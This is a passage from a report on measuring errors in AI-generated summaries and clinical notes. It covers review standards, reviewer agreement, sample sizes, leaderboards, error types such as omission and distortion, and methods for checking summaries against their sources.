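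The instruction also affected which errors and which products looked worst. Strict review upheld 4.3% of the candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while lenient review upheld 88.5%. Under lenient review, the gap between the best and worst products in the share of candidates upheld shrank from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and the two worst products changed places. A buyer who compares two suppliers' published error rates therefore learns little unless both used the same standard.

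Strict and lenient standards give different error rates, and neither is the true one. A strict standard suits a team that needs a count it can defend against a sceptical supplier. For estimating how much correcting staff will have to do, a lenient standard is closer to what they would correct anyway.

Some rules about what counts as an error affect the measured rate but are easy to overlook. Fox and colleagues had a model audit 40 rejected omissions, and it attributed ten of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A doctor who doesn't find an allergy in the allergy section may well call that an omission, even if the note mentions it elsewhere. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe company's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported.

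### Disagreement between reviewers

People given the same written standard can still apply it differently. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A simple percentage hides this kind of disagreement when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 outputs, and only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 outputs, five that both flagged and 85 that neither did, which sounds good. But two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

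κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

That is only moderate agreement. With little effort, a team can check how well its own reviewers agree by having them all mark the same 30 or so outputs first. They can then discuss the differences and rewrite the unclear parts of the standard before the real count begins.

Reviewers may also be too generous when they give a single verdict on a whole document. Strictly, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) suggests that people pass a summary when most of it is right. The study used four public datasets in which annotators had given each summary one verdict, and had five open models mark every sentence. On two of the datasets, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence marks more closely than the lowest mark, whichever model did the marking. On the other two, this was true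 for three of the five models.

The researchers then examined summaries that people had passed even though all five models had flagged the same sentence. A person rechecked 78 of these sentences against the source and confirmed 61 as errors. The sample is small, but the remedy takes little effort. Reviewers mark each sentence, and the team uses those marks to decide whether the document passes.

### Choosing the unit of counting

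In a study by Asgari and colleagues, two clinicians compared every sentence of 450 notes with the consultation transcripts, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found 191 unsupported sentences out of 12,999 (1.47%). Asgari and colleagues count all 191 as hallucinations, but only 82 were fabrications as this report uses the word. Another 56 contradicted what someone had said in the consultation.

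The 1.47% error rate is per sentence, but people sign whole notes. If errors were independent, a 25-sentence note would have a 69% chance of containing none (0.9853^25), so about 31% of such notes would contain at least one. This is close to the census's 31.3% only by coincidence, since the two teams counted different kinds of error under different standards.

In practice errors are not independent, because a long or muddled consultation is likely to produce several. The 191 sentences would affect 42% of the 450 notes if each was in a different note, but only about 8% if there were five in each affected note. The sentence rate is the same in both cases, so the team has to count notes as well.

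Error rates are easy to misread when their denominators differ. Asgari and colleagues report that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences, while 1.47% of note sentences were unsupported. The first rate is a little over twice the second, but a transcript has far more sentences than a note, so there were about nine times as many omissions (1,712) as unsupported sentences (191). Unsupported sentences were more likely to be major, at 44% compared with 17%, yet there were still more than three times as many major omissions.

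Studies that use the same unit can get similar results. Physicians in a UC Davis pilot reported an accidental omission in 18% of their AI-drafted notes, and the census found at least one in 15.4% of notes. For most deployments, the natural unit is whatever a person approves or acts on, such as a note, an email or a pull request. Sentence counts also help when comparing outputs of different lengths.

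The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions or the workflow. In one experiment, GPT-4 produced one major unsupported statement in 25 notes. In another, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, it produced 25 such statements. An organisation therefore has to measure the error rate of its own configuration.

### How many outputs to check

If the housing association checks 100 replies and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. When a check finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

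The same formula gives the sample size needed to find a rare error. If an error occurs in 1% of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* outputs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 outputs and reaches 95% at 299. An organisation that produces thousands of replies a week may care about much rarer errors, which are easier to find by searching the kinds of case where it expects them than by sampling at random.

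These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error they read. If they notice only half, finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with a serious error rate of about 6%.

When the sample does contain errors, a confidence interval shows how precise the measured error rate is. If 24 of 300 replies contain an error, the rate is 8%, and the 95% interval is 5.4% to 11.6% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many replies.

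Comparing two products' error rates takes more outputs than people expect. The 115 notes in the census's retest gave an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, and Fox and colleagues warn that a sample of that size will not distinguish products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points. A team needs about 330 separate cases from each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 25% and 35%.

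Outputs that share a source provide less information about the error rate than outputs from separate sources, because a confusing transcript may affect every note written from it. Asgari and colleagues used the same 25 transcripts throughout, so their 450 notes carry less information than notes on 450 different consultations would. The census accounted for this by calculating its interval from repeated resampling of whole consultations, with all their notes. A housing association with ten emails about one leaking roof should likewise resample them as a group.

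### What public leaderboards measure

Public faithfulness leaderboards offer error rates without any of this work. The best known comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Vectara gives each model a set of articles and asks for summaries that use only the text supplied. Its own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count against a model, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

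On 12 August 2025, the leading models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1% when summarising articles with a median length of about 217 words. That November, Vectara replaced its 1,000 or so articles with more than 7,700, which included legal, medical and technical texts and were up to 32,000 tokens long. On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. All of these models have since had successors, so the current table is more useful for choosing a model now.

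Vectara also changed the prompt and switched from an open version of its detector to a commercial one, so the new documents may not explain the whole rise. They probably explain much of it, because rates within the new set were higher for longer and more complex articles. A low rate on news stories is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on 40-page contracts.

The detector, HHEM, makes many mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues at Vectara and the University of Waterloo, 2025) tested the open version on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. HHEM averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries, and none of the existing methods reached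 78%.

Their alternative, FaithJudge, gives an LLM judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84% on FaithBench, a set of deliberately difficult cases. It also ranked ten models more as people did, reversing the human order in six of the 45 pairs, compared with 16 for the old leaderboard. The human ranking itself depended on whether true additions from outside the article counted as errors.

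Even a good ranking would measure only faithfulness. Tamber and colleagues point out that a program could get a perfect score by copying the whole article. A team can use a leaderboard to decide which models to test, but not to estimate how often one of them will err on the team's own documents.

A team that uses an automatic judge on its own outputs has to correct for the judge's mistakes. On FaithBench, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 bad summaries, a catch rate of 81%, and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones, a false alarm rate of 13%. If only 3% of summaries were really bad, a judge with those rates would flag about 15%, and most of the flags would be false. The correction is:

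true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 20% of summaries, the estimated error rate is (0.20 − 0.133) / (0.813 − 0.133), or about 10%. FaithBench's rates will not hold for other documents, so the team first has to measure the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate on outputs its own reviewers have marked.

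## How summaries go wrong

Most errors in summaries are omissions and distortions, as in the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied. Fabrication is usually rarer when the source is a complete written document, but it becomes more common when the source contains little information or is hard to hear.

Omissions and distortions are easy to miss because the summary still reads well. Take this invented paragraph from a report on an exercise class:

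> Between January and June, 46 residents aged over 80 at two care homes attended a twice-weekly balance class. They had 22 falls, compared with 31 in the previous six months. Both homes also improved their corridor lighting in January, so we do not know whether the class made any difference. The physiotherapist thought it might suit residents with mild dementia, but none took part. Two residents injured a shoulder during the exercises and dropped out.

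A model might summarise it like this:

> A twice-weekly balance class for 46 residents aged over 80 at two care homes reduced falls from 31 to 22 over six months. The report found that the class is also suitable for residents with mild dementia.

All the numbers are correct, and both sentences have some basis in the source. The summary still contains three errors:

| In the summary | In the source | Error |
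|---|---|---|
| The class "reduced falls" | The new lighting may explain the drop | Distorted certainty |
| "The report found" that the class suits residents with mild dementia | One physiotherapist thought that it might | Distorted attribution |
| No mention of injuries | Two residents injured a shoulder | Omission |

A manager who read only the summary might extend the class to residents with dementia without knowing that anyone had been hurt.

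### How these errors arise

A model can write a summary without first ranking the facts by their importance to the reader. It produces text that is likely given the source and the instructions, so which facts it includes depends heavily on what similar summaries usually contain. Summaries of evaluations nearly always give the number of participants and the main result, but many don't mention injuries. A model is therefore particularly likely to leave out an unusual fact that matters a great deal to one reader.

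The instructions also affect what a summary includes. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) tested models on summarising court decisions for different readers, such as judges, prosecutors and attorneys. The models chose facts and reasoning that fitted the reader's role, even when the instructions also asked for balance. A prosecutor who mentions their job in the request may get a summary that leaves out points a defence lawyer would want.

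Distortions often come from compression. Qualifications take up space, and a sentence usually stays grammatical without them, so "may have reduced falls in this group" easily becomes "reduces falls". Speakers' names are just as easy to drop, and one person's opinion then reads like the conclusion of the whole document.

Fabrication is most likely when the format calls for something the source lacks. A clinical note normally has a heading for the physical examination, which may be why scribes in the *One note in three* census wrote up examinations for telephone calls. Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner, a medical news outlet, that scribes "tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding language".

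A model has fewer gaps to fill when it works from a full written source. For *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of scientific papers and summaries, two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of 50 machine learning papers. They found that 91.7% were fully supported. The rest were partly supported, which suggests distortion. The annotators rated only what the model had written, so their figures don't measure how much it left out.

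### Have models matched human summarisers?

Pu and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred model summaries to human ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models summarised news about as well as professional freelancers.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 between March and May that year. Their five datasets covered Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks, and EU legislation in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 documents, three people saw the source, one human summary and the five model summaries, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored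 each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

Depending on the model and dataset, the human summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Its average lead was 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness, which measures whether the key information is there, and on faithfulness. On coherence, GPT and Claude were ahead by 0.13 to 0.25 points. (Liu and colleagues' "faithfulness" overlaps with factuality, because annotators could use reliable outside sources to confirm general knowledge.)

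The coherence result helps explain the earlier findings. Readers can judge a summary's fluency from the summary alone, but they have to know the source to notice what is missing. When researchers ask only which summary people prefer, people can choose a fluent one that leaves out important points.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also asked for an overall ranking, and their annotators still preferred the human summaries. But those annotators had the source in front of them, had already scored informativeness and faithfulness separately, and had passed a qualifying test that most candidates failed. An organisation that asks staff which of two summaries they prefer, without showing them the source, creates conditions closer to those that favour models.

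Earlier claims that models hallucinate less than people may also have arisen because people who write about science for the public often add true background that is not in the paper. When Liu and colleagues checked the science summaries against the source alone, the human summaries scored 0.69 out of 1 for factual support and the models' scored 0.72 to 0.75. When the checks also allowed evidence from the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models'. Much of the material people had added was true but not supported by the source.

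The models may have seen some of the human summaries during training, so the researchers commissioned 120 new ones. With these, the humans' lead over the models on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. But each writer had up to two hours per document, which few employees can spare. The study is good evidence that careful people summarise better than these models, but not that hurried colleagues do.

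Liu and colleagues also gave the models their own unpublished paper and asked for an abstract. Each of the five abstracts contained at least one error, for a total of eight. Claude wrote that the study had measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, when it had used Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini changed the name of a checking method from FaStFact to FactCheck. In both cases, the model replaced an unusual term with a more common one, much like the riddle answers described earlier. Qwen gave one method a range of scores that the paper does not report for any single method. Five abstracts are far too few to estimate an error rate, but none of these errors would stand out to someone who had not read the paper.

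### What doctors found in AI-drafted notes

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health in California used an unnamed vendor's AI scribe to draft 7,545 clinical notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), they assessed 356 of the notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A rating of 4 or 5 meant potentially serious harm.

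| Error | Notes affected | Notes with an error of this type rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information included wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained a potentially serious error, and some contained more than one. One note left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan. Among the milder errors, one note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another changed "have blood drawn one week before the follow-up" to "in one week".

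Asgari and colleagues found far more major omissions than major unsupported sentences, while at UC Davis serious fabrications slightly outnumbered serious omissions. The numbers are small, but the difference may also come from the method. Asgari's reviewers compared each note with a transcript, whereas the UC Davis doctors judged notes of their own appointments, typically about four hours later. A doctor who has forgotten a patient's remark won't notice that it is missing, so the UC Davis figure of 18% may well be too low.

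The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the 7,545 notes, and doctors had left 14.9% of those 960 unchanged. The unchanged notes may not have needed any changes, since 68% of the assessed notes had no reported problem, but the editing data don't show how many of them contained an error. Individual doctors edited to very different degrees, changing between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average.

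The UC Davis pilot did not include notes written without AI. A Veterans Health Administration study by Reddy and colleagues, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, compared AI notes with notes written by clinicians. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged appointments. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

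The human notes scored higher in every case. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where Federal Practitioner reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for people and 20.3 for the scribes. For chest pain, the medical reference service epocrates reports a smaller gap, 42.2 to 34.8. The scribes did worst on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, and they fell further behind when recordings had background noise or a speaker wore a mask.

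Reddy and colleagues could not name the products for contractual reasons. The scribes probably date from early 2024. The study was part of a government "technology sprint", and Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs contest for such tools between January and May of that year. If that is the same contest, the results are weak evidence about the scribes on sale now. The study also compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes, and the clinicians who wrote those notes had no other patients waiting.

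Smaller studies have favoured AI scribes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic, AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, in which the researchers evaluated their own product on 97 appointments, found that the AI notes were more thorough than the doctors' but more prone to hallucination. Clinicians who write notes during a normal working day may leave out a good deal, so a scribe can be more thorough than they are, even if it would be less thorough than a clinician with more time.

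### Findings that grow broader

Summaries of research often make a finding sound more general than it was. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models released up to early 2025 write 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a finding about particular participants into a statement about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

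In one case, researchers found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, and the number rose to 80 when the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The same instruction also worsened the summaries of most other models that received it, though not those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained such conclusions.

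Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full medical articles with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's readers. They describe the model summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain a broad conclusion, but their figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the model summaries did, a little over twice as many. Some of the changes they counted are also mild. For example, in a summary about coffee and heartbeats, "did not result in" became "does not significantly increase", a change many readers would accept.

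Those models are now old, but newer ones still overstate what papers establish. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 by asking whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, all taken from newly accepted papers that the models could not find. In 43 cases, a model described an earlier paper as answering the question or coming very close, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. The task involves more than summarising, but both require judging how much a paper establishes. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions, so they had not simply failed to understand the papers.

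Summaries can also add claims that are not in the source. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The instructions prohibited outside information. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (no violation). The average for unsupported claims was 1.55, the lowest of the six, so at least 23 of the 51 summaries had a clear violation.

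The *SciZoom* annotators, by contrast, found no wholly unsupported statements. A single annotator may have been unusually strict, but the tasks also differed. Williams's models had only a short registry record and had to explain the trial to a particular audience in 150 to 200 words. A patient needs to know what the drug does and why the result matters, and if the record doesn't explain this, the model has to add it or leave the reader puzzled. Limiting a summary to what the source supports may therefore mean accepting a shorter one.

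### Different summaries for different people

A model may also describe two people differently when their circumstances are the same. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, then summarised both versions. Llama 3 treated men and women alike, but Gemma put more emphasis on men's health problems and played down women's needs more often. Because councils use such records to decide who receives care, a woman could get less help than a man with the same needs.

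Ordinary review is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias because each summary can look reasonable by itself. The UC Davis doctors reported bias in only four of 356 notes, but they never saw what the scribe would have written if a female patient had been male. An organisation can look for this bias with the matched sets described earlier, changing only the person's gender, ethnicity or age.

### What raises the error rate

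Long documents are harder to summarise. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers in their test into three groups by length. The human lead over the models on informativeness grew from 0.18 points in the shortest group to 0.54 in the longest, and the lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. On the longest papers, the models also lost their advantage in coherence. One likely reason is that models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input.

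Summaries of several sources can go wrong in more ways. The sources may contradict each other, a detail from one can be attributed to another, and an agent summarising a folder may skip files. The evidence that using several sources raises the overall error rate is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, humans outperformed models by about the same margin on groups of news articles as on single documents. The evidence is clearer for conversations. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six scribes in Canada and found that side conversations, extra speakers and complex conditions all affected the quality of the notes.

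Numbers are another weak point, and a wrong number often reads as naturally as the right one. In Williams's trial summaries, the accuracy of numerical results had the second-lowest average score, 2.29 out of 3.

The factual accuracy of the models' summaries of the EU legislation also varied between the 24 languages, broadly in line with how much material exists in each. All 24 are official EU languages with plenty of published text, so summaries in languages with much less, such as those in *ELR-1000*, are probably less accurate.

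Models can omit more facts when summarising unusual types of case, even when the documents look alike. The undated project *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* had six small, older models summarise criminal cases and reports an "accuracy" of 93% for shoplifting and 84% for terrorism. These figures are the share of required facts that appeared in the summaries, so they measure omission. A summary with every required fact and an invented conviction would still score 100%.

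The models therefore left out about 7% of the required facts in shoplifting cases and 16% in terrorism cases. A terrorism summary was 91% as likely as a shoplifting summary to include a given fact (84.3% divided by 92.7%). The project's commentary puts this at 40% because it treats the odds ratio of 0.4 as a ratio of probabilities. The difference still matters for whole summaries. If a case has ten required facts and omissions are independent, a summary would include all ten about 47% of the time for shoplifting and 18% of the time for terrorism.

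The size of the gap also depends on how the software checks whether a fact is present. When the project counted facts by similarity of wording instead of exact matches, the terrorism figure fell to 74%, while shoplifting stayed at 93%. The results don't show why terrorism cases were harder. The models may have been trained on fewer such cases, or the cases may be longer or more complicated.

The models also differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash included 95% of the required facts for shoplifting and 94% for terrorism, while GPT-4o mini dropped from 93% to 72%. Someone who tested only shoplifting cases would have thought the two models almost equally good. Doshi-Velez and Glassman likewise argue that, in public services generally, summarising meetings for one agency is a different task from summarising them for another, and that no organisation can test every variation in advance. They conclude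 that the people who use a summary will often have to check it themselves, for their own purpose and against their own documents.

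## Checking a summary against its source

Someone who reads only the summary of the balance class cannot tell that it leaves out the injuries. To find the omission, a checker has to start from the source, decide which of its facts matter and look for each one in the summary. That can take as much work as writing the summary. Tracing each statement in the summary back to the source is quicker, because a summary has few statements, but it finds only fabrications and distortions.

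*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a source a reader must check to find most of a summary's omissions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and software marked source sentences that seemed important and missing from them. To catch about 90% of omissions, the software had to mark 26% to 29% of the sentences in radiology reports and consultation transcripts, and 62% to 72% in long hospital records and biomedical articles. For the long records and articles, checking every marked sentence means rereading most of the source.

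The figures for long documents are high partly because of how an omission is defined. GPT-5, which supplied the reference labels, labelled 44% to 61% of the sentences in those documents as important and missing. The summaries were a seventh to a thirteenth as long as their sources, so they could not have included all of that material. A team that decides in advance which facts a summary must contain has much less to check. It can then combine several partial checks, starting with the ones that take the least effort.

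### Links from statements to passages

Linking each statement in a summary to the passage behind it saves the reader from having to search for that passage. In a study for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked a model's answers about police reports, legal and financial documents and scientific papers. When they had no linked passage, or one that told them too little, they often went back to keyword search. For example, one passage from a report on the use of force named the "involved officer" but left it unclear whether he had used force.

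A link from a statement in the summary to a passage in the source shows only that the software selected that passage. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, but a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the statement.

Readers may not check a summary against its source even when the links are good. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. They had ordinary citations for one task and, for the other, a display that matched each claim to its evidence and listed claims from the papers that the text had left out. The researchers trusted the model less with the detailed display but did not edit its text more heavily. Their feedback suggests that the display was cluttered and that they had too little time. An organisation therefore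 shouldn't count a summary as checked just because it has links.

Links also cover only what the summary contains, so they don't show which facts it omits. When there are many sources, displaying them all can partly make up for this. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) lays the sources out in one view, where users can see whether the summary covers the relevant ones. In its user study, this worked better than the usual list of citations.

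### Automatic support checks

An LLM judge can compare every sentence of a summary with the source and flag those without support. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each sentence five times, averaged the ratings, and used documents with labelled errors to set the cut-off for a flag. The judge flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences, depending on the type of document, and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. By these figures, between about a fifth and a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported. That many false alarms is tolerable when a typical summary has between one and eight flags.

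GPT-5 also supplied the labels for this test, and two related models may make the same mistakes. But the judge did about as well when clinicians supplied the labels, flagging 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported in a set of 46 documents. The cut-offs were less reliable on other kinds of document, so each team has to set its own.

Support checks, however, address hallucinations, which are less common than omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

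### Why LLM judges miss omissions

One can also ask the judge whether anything is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026 by the same team as the *One note in three* census, tested whether this works.

The researchers needed clinical notes from which a known fact was certainly missing. They could not treat doctors' notes as complete, because all 98 they examined from two public collections differed from their transcripts in some way that could matter, with an average of about 11 such differences per note in one collection and seven in the other. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the list, and repaired the notes to match. Then they made copies of the repaired notes with a single change in each. The flawed copy lacks a fact in 298 of the 500 resulting pairs and contains an added or altered one in the other 202.

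They tested eight versions of a judge built on a GPT model. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only that the source supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound version of the same note, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight versions achieved 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

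In real use there is no sound version of the note to compare with, and the results for single notes were worse. The yes-or-no judges that checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of sound ones. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound ones.

The team reworded the instructions and had an optimiser rewrite the prompt. These changes mostly made the judges flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both. Letting the basic judge reason at length raised its result for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs, but its results for added content also improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a single question, catching 19.9% of notes with an omission while wrongly flagging 2.1% of sound notes. It was still far better at detecting added or altered content (0.96) than omissions (0.68).

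This is probably because a judge can look up a statement in the source, but has nothing to look up when asked whether anything is missing. The paper cites earlier research on edited documents, in which inserting a marker wherever text was missing recovered much of the lost accuracy. A reviewer cannot do this without already knowing what is missing.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The repair replaces the open question with many narrow ones:

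1. A model lists the facts in the source without seeing the summary, so the summary cannot influence the list.
2. A model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks separately whether each fact is present, partly present or absent in the summary.
4. The software flags the summary if any critical fact is absent.

For the balance class, the list might look like this:

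| Fact in the report | Grade | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| 46 residents aged over 80 attended a twice-weekly class | Supporting | Present |
| They had 22 falls, compared with 31 in the previous six months | Critical | Present |
| Both homes improved their lighting, so the cause of the drop is unknown | Critical | Absent |
| The physiotherapist thought the class might suit residents with mild dementia | Supporting | Partly present |
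| No residents with mild dementia took part | Critical | Absent |
| Two residents injured a shoulder and dropped out | Critical | Absent |

The software flags the summary and names three missing facts, which the manager can find in the report within a minute. But if the summary also contained an invented sentence about the class saving £4,000, every answer in the table would stay the same, so a fact list has to be used alongside a support check.

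The grades need a written definition. Under the paper's rubric, a fact is critical if getting it wrong in the summary would make the next reader act differently or would remove a safeguard. When two leading models graded facts without the rubric, their agreement was only 0.18 on Cohen's kappa. With the rubric, two models from different developers reached 0.66, but they were a different pair and graded a larger set of facts.

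Flagging a note when any critical fact is absent catches more omissions than averaging the answers into a coverage score, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Sound notes scored 95.3% on average, and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. On a held-out set, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a cut-off on the average score with the same false alarm rate caught 7.6%.

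The optimiser had arrived at the same idea independently. One of its prompts told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, all in a single call. The prompt started to work once the team gave the model enough room to reason. On the main set of 293 notes with an omission and 112 sound notes, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Price per note | What a flag contains |
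|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 | A verdict |
| Fact list with separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its grade |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

These catch rates are modest. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack something important. The fact list would flag about 37 of them, along with 23 sound notes, and miss 113. The single prompt would flag about 55, along with 53 sound notes, and miss 95. A flag is worth following up, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a note is complete. Both methods do better on critical omissions, where the fact list catches 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%.

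Results were less clear when the researchers ran both methods on 261 real notes from their census. The fact list caught 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission but flagged 22.4% of those in which the census had found no errors. For the single prompt, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the census used a strict standard. With a new cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A team that adopts either method should therefore expect to adjust it using its own documents. The researchers designed the fact-list method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

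A cheaper way to decide which facts matter is to learn from old summaries. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a record a clinician would reflect in the summary. An LLM judge then checks a new summary for only the 100 highest-ranked sentences, which takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini chose the important sentences. Both clinicians confirmed only 2.8 and 0.7, respectively.

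Nobody knows what share of all omissions this method finds, because measuring it would have required clinicians to read whole records of about 580 sentences each. The method also needs an archive of summaries written by people. A model trained on what clinicians usually include may rank an unusual but important fact too low.

### High-risk details and full readings

Some details justify a human check whatever the software finds. In a clinical note, these include allergies, doses and instructions on when to seek help. In a contract summary, they might be sums, deadlines and termination rights. The reader compares only these details with the source.

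This also catches a kind of omission that the automatic methods mostly miss. In 57 of the test notes, the main statement of a fact was missing but another mention of it remained, nearly always under a different heading. The fact list flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who looks under "Allergies" and finds nothing will notice the gap immediately, even if the plan mentions the allergy further down.

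Reading the full source takes more time than any other check, so most teams can do it only for a sample of summaries. The reader should list the important facts before opening the summary, for the same reason the model does. A full reading can reveal omitted facts that nobody thought to put on the list of required facts, and the team can then add them. It also shows how many errors the quicker checks miss.

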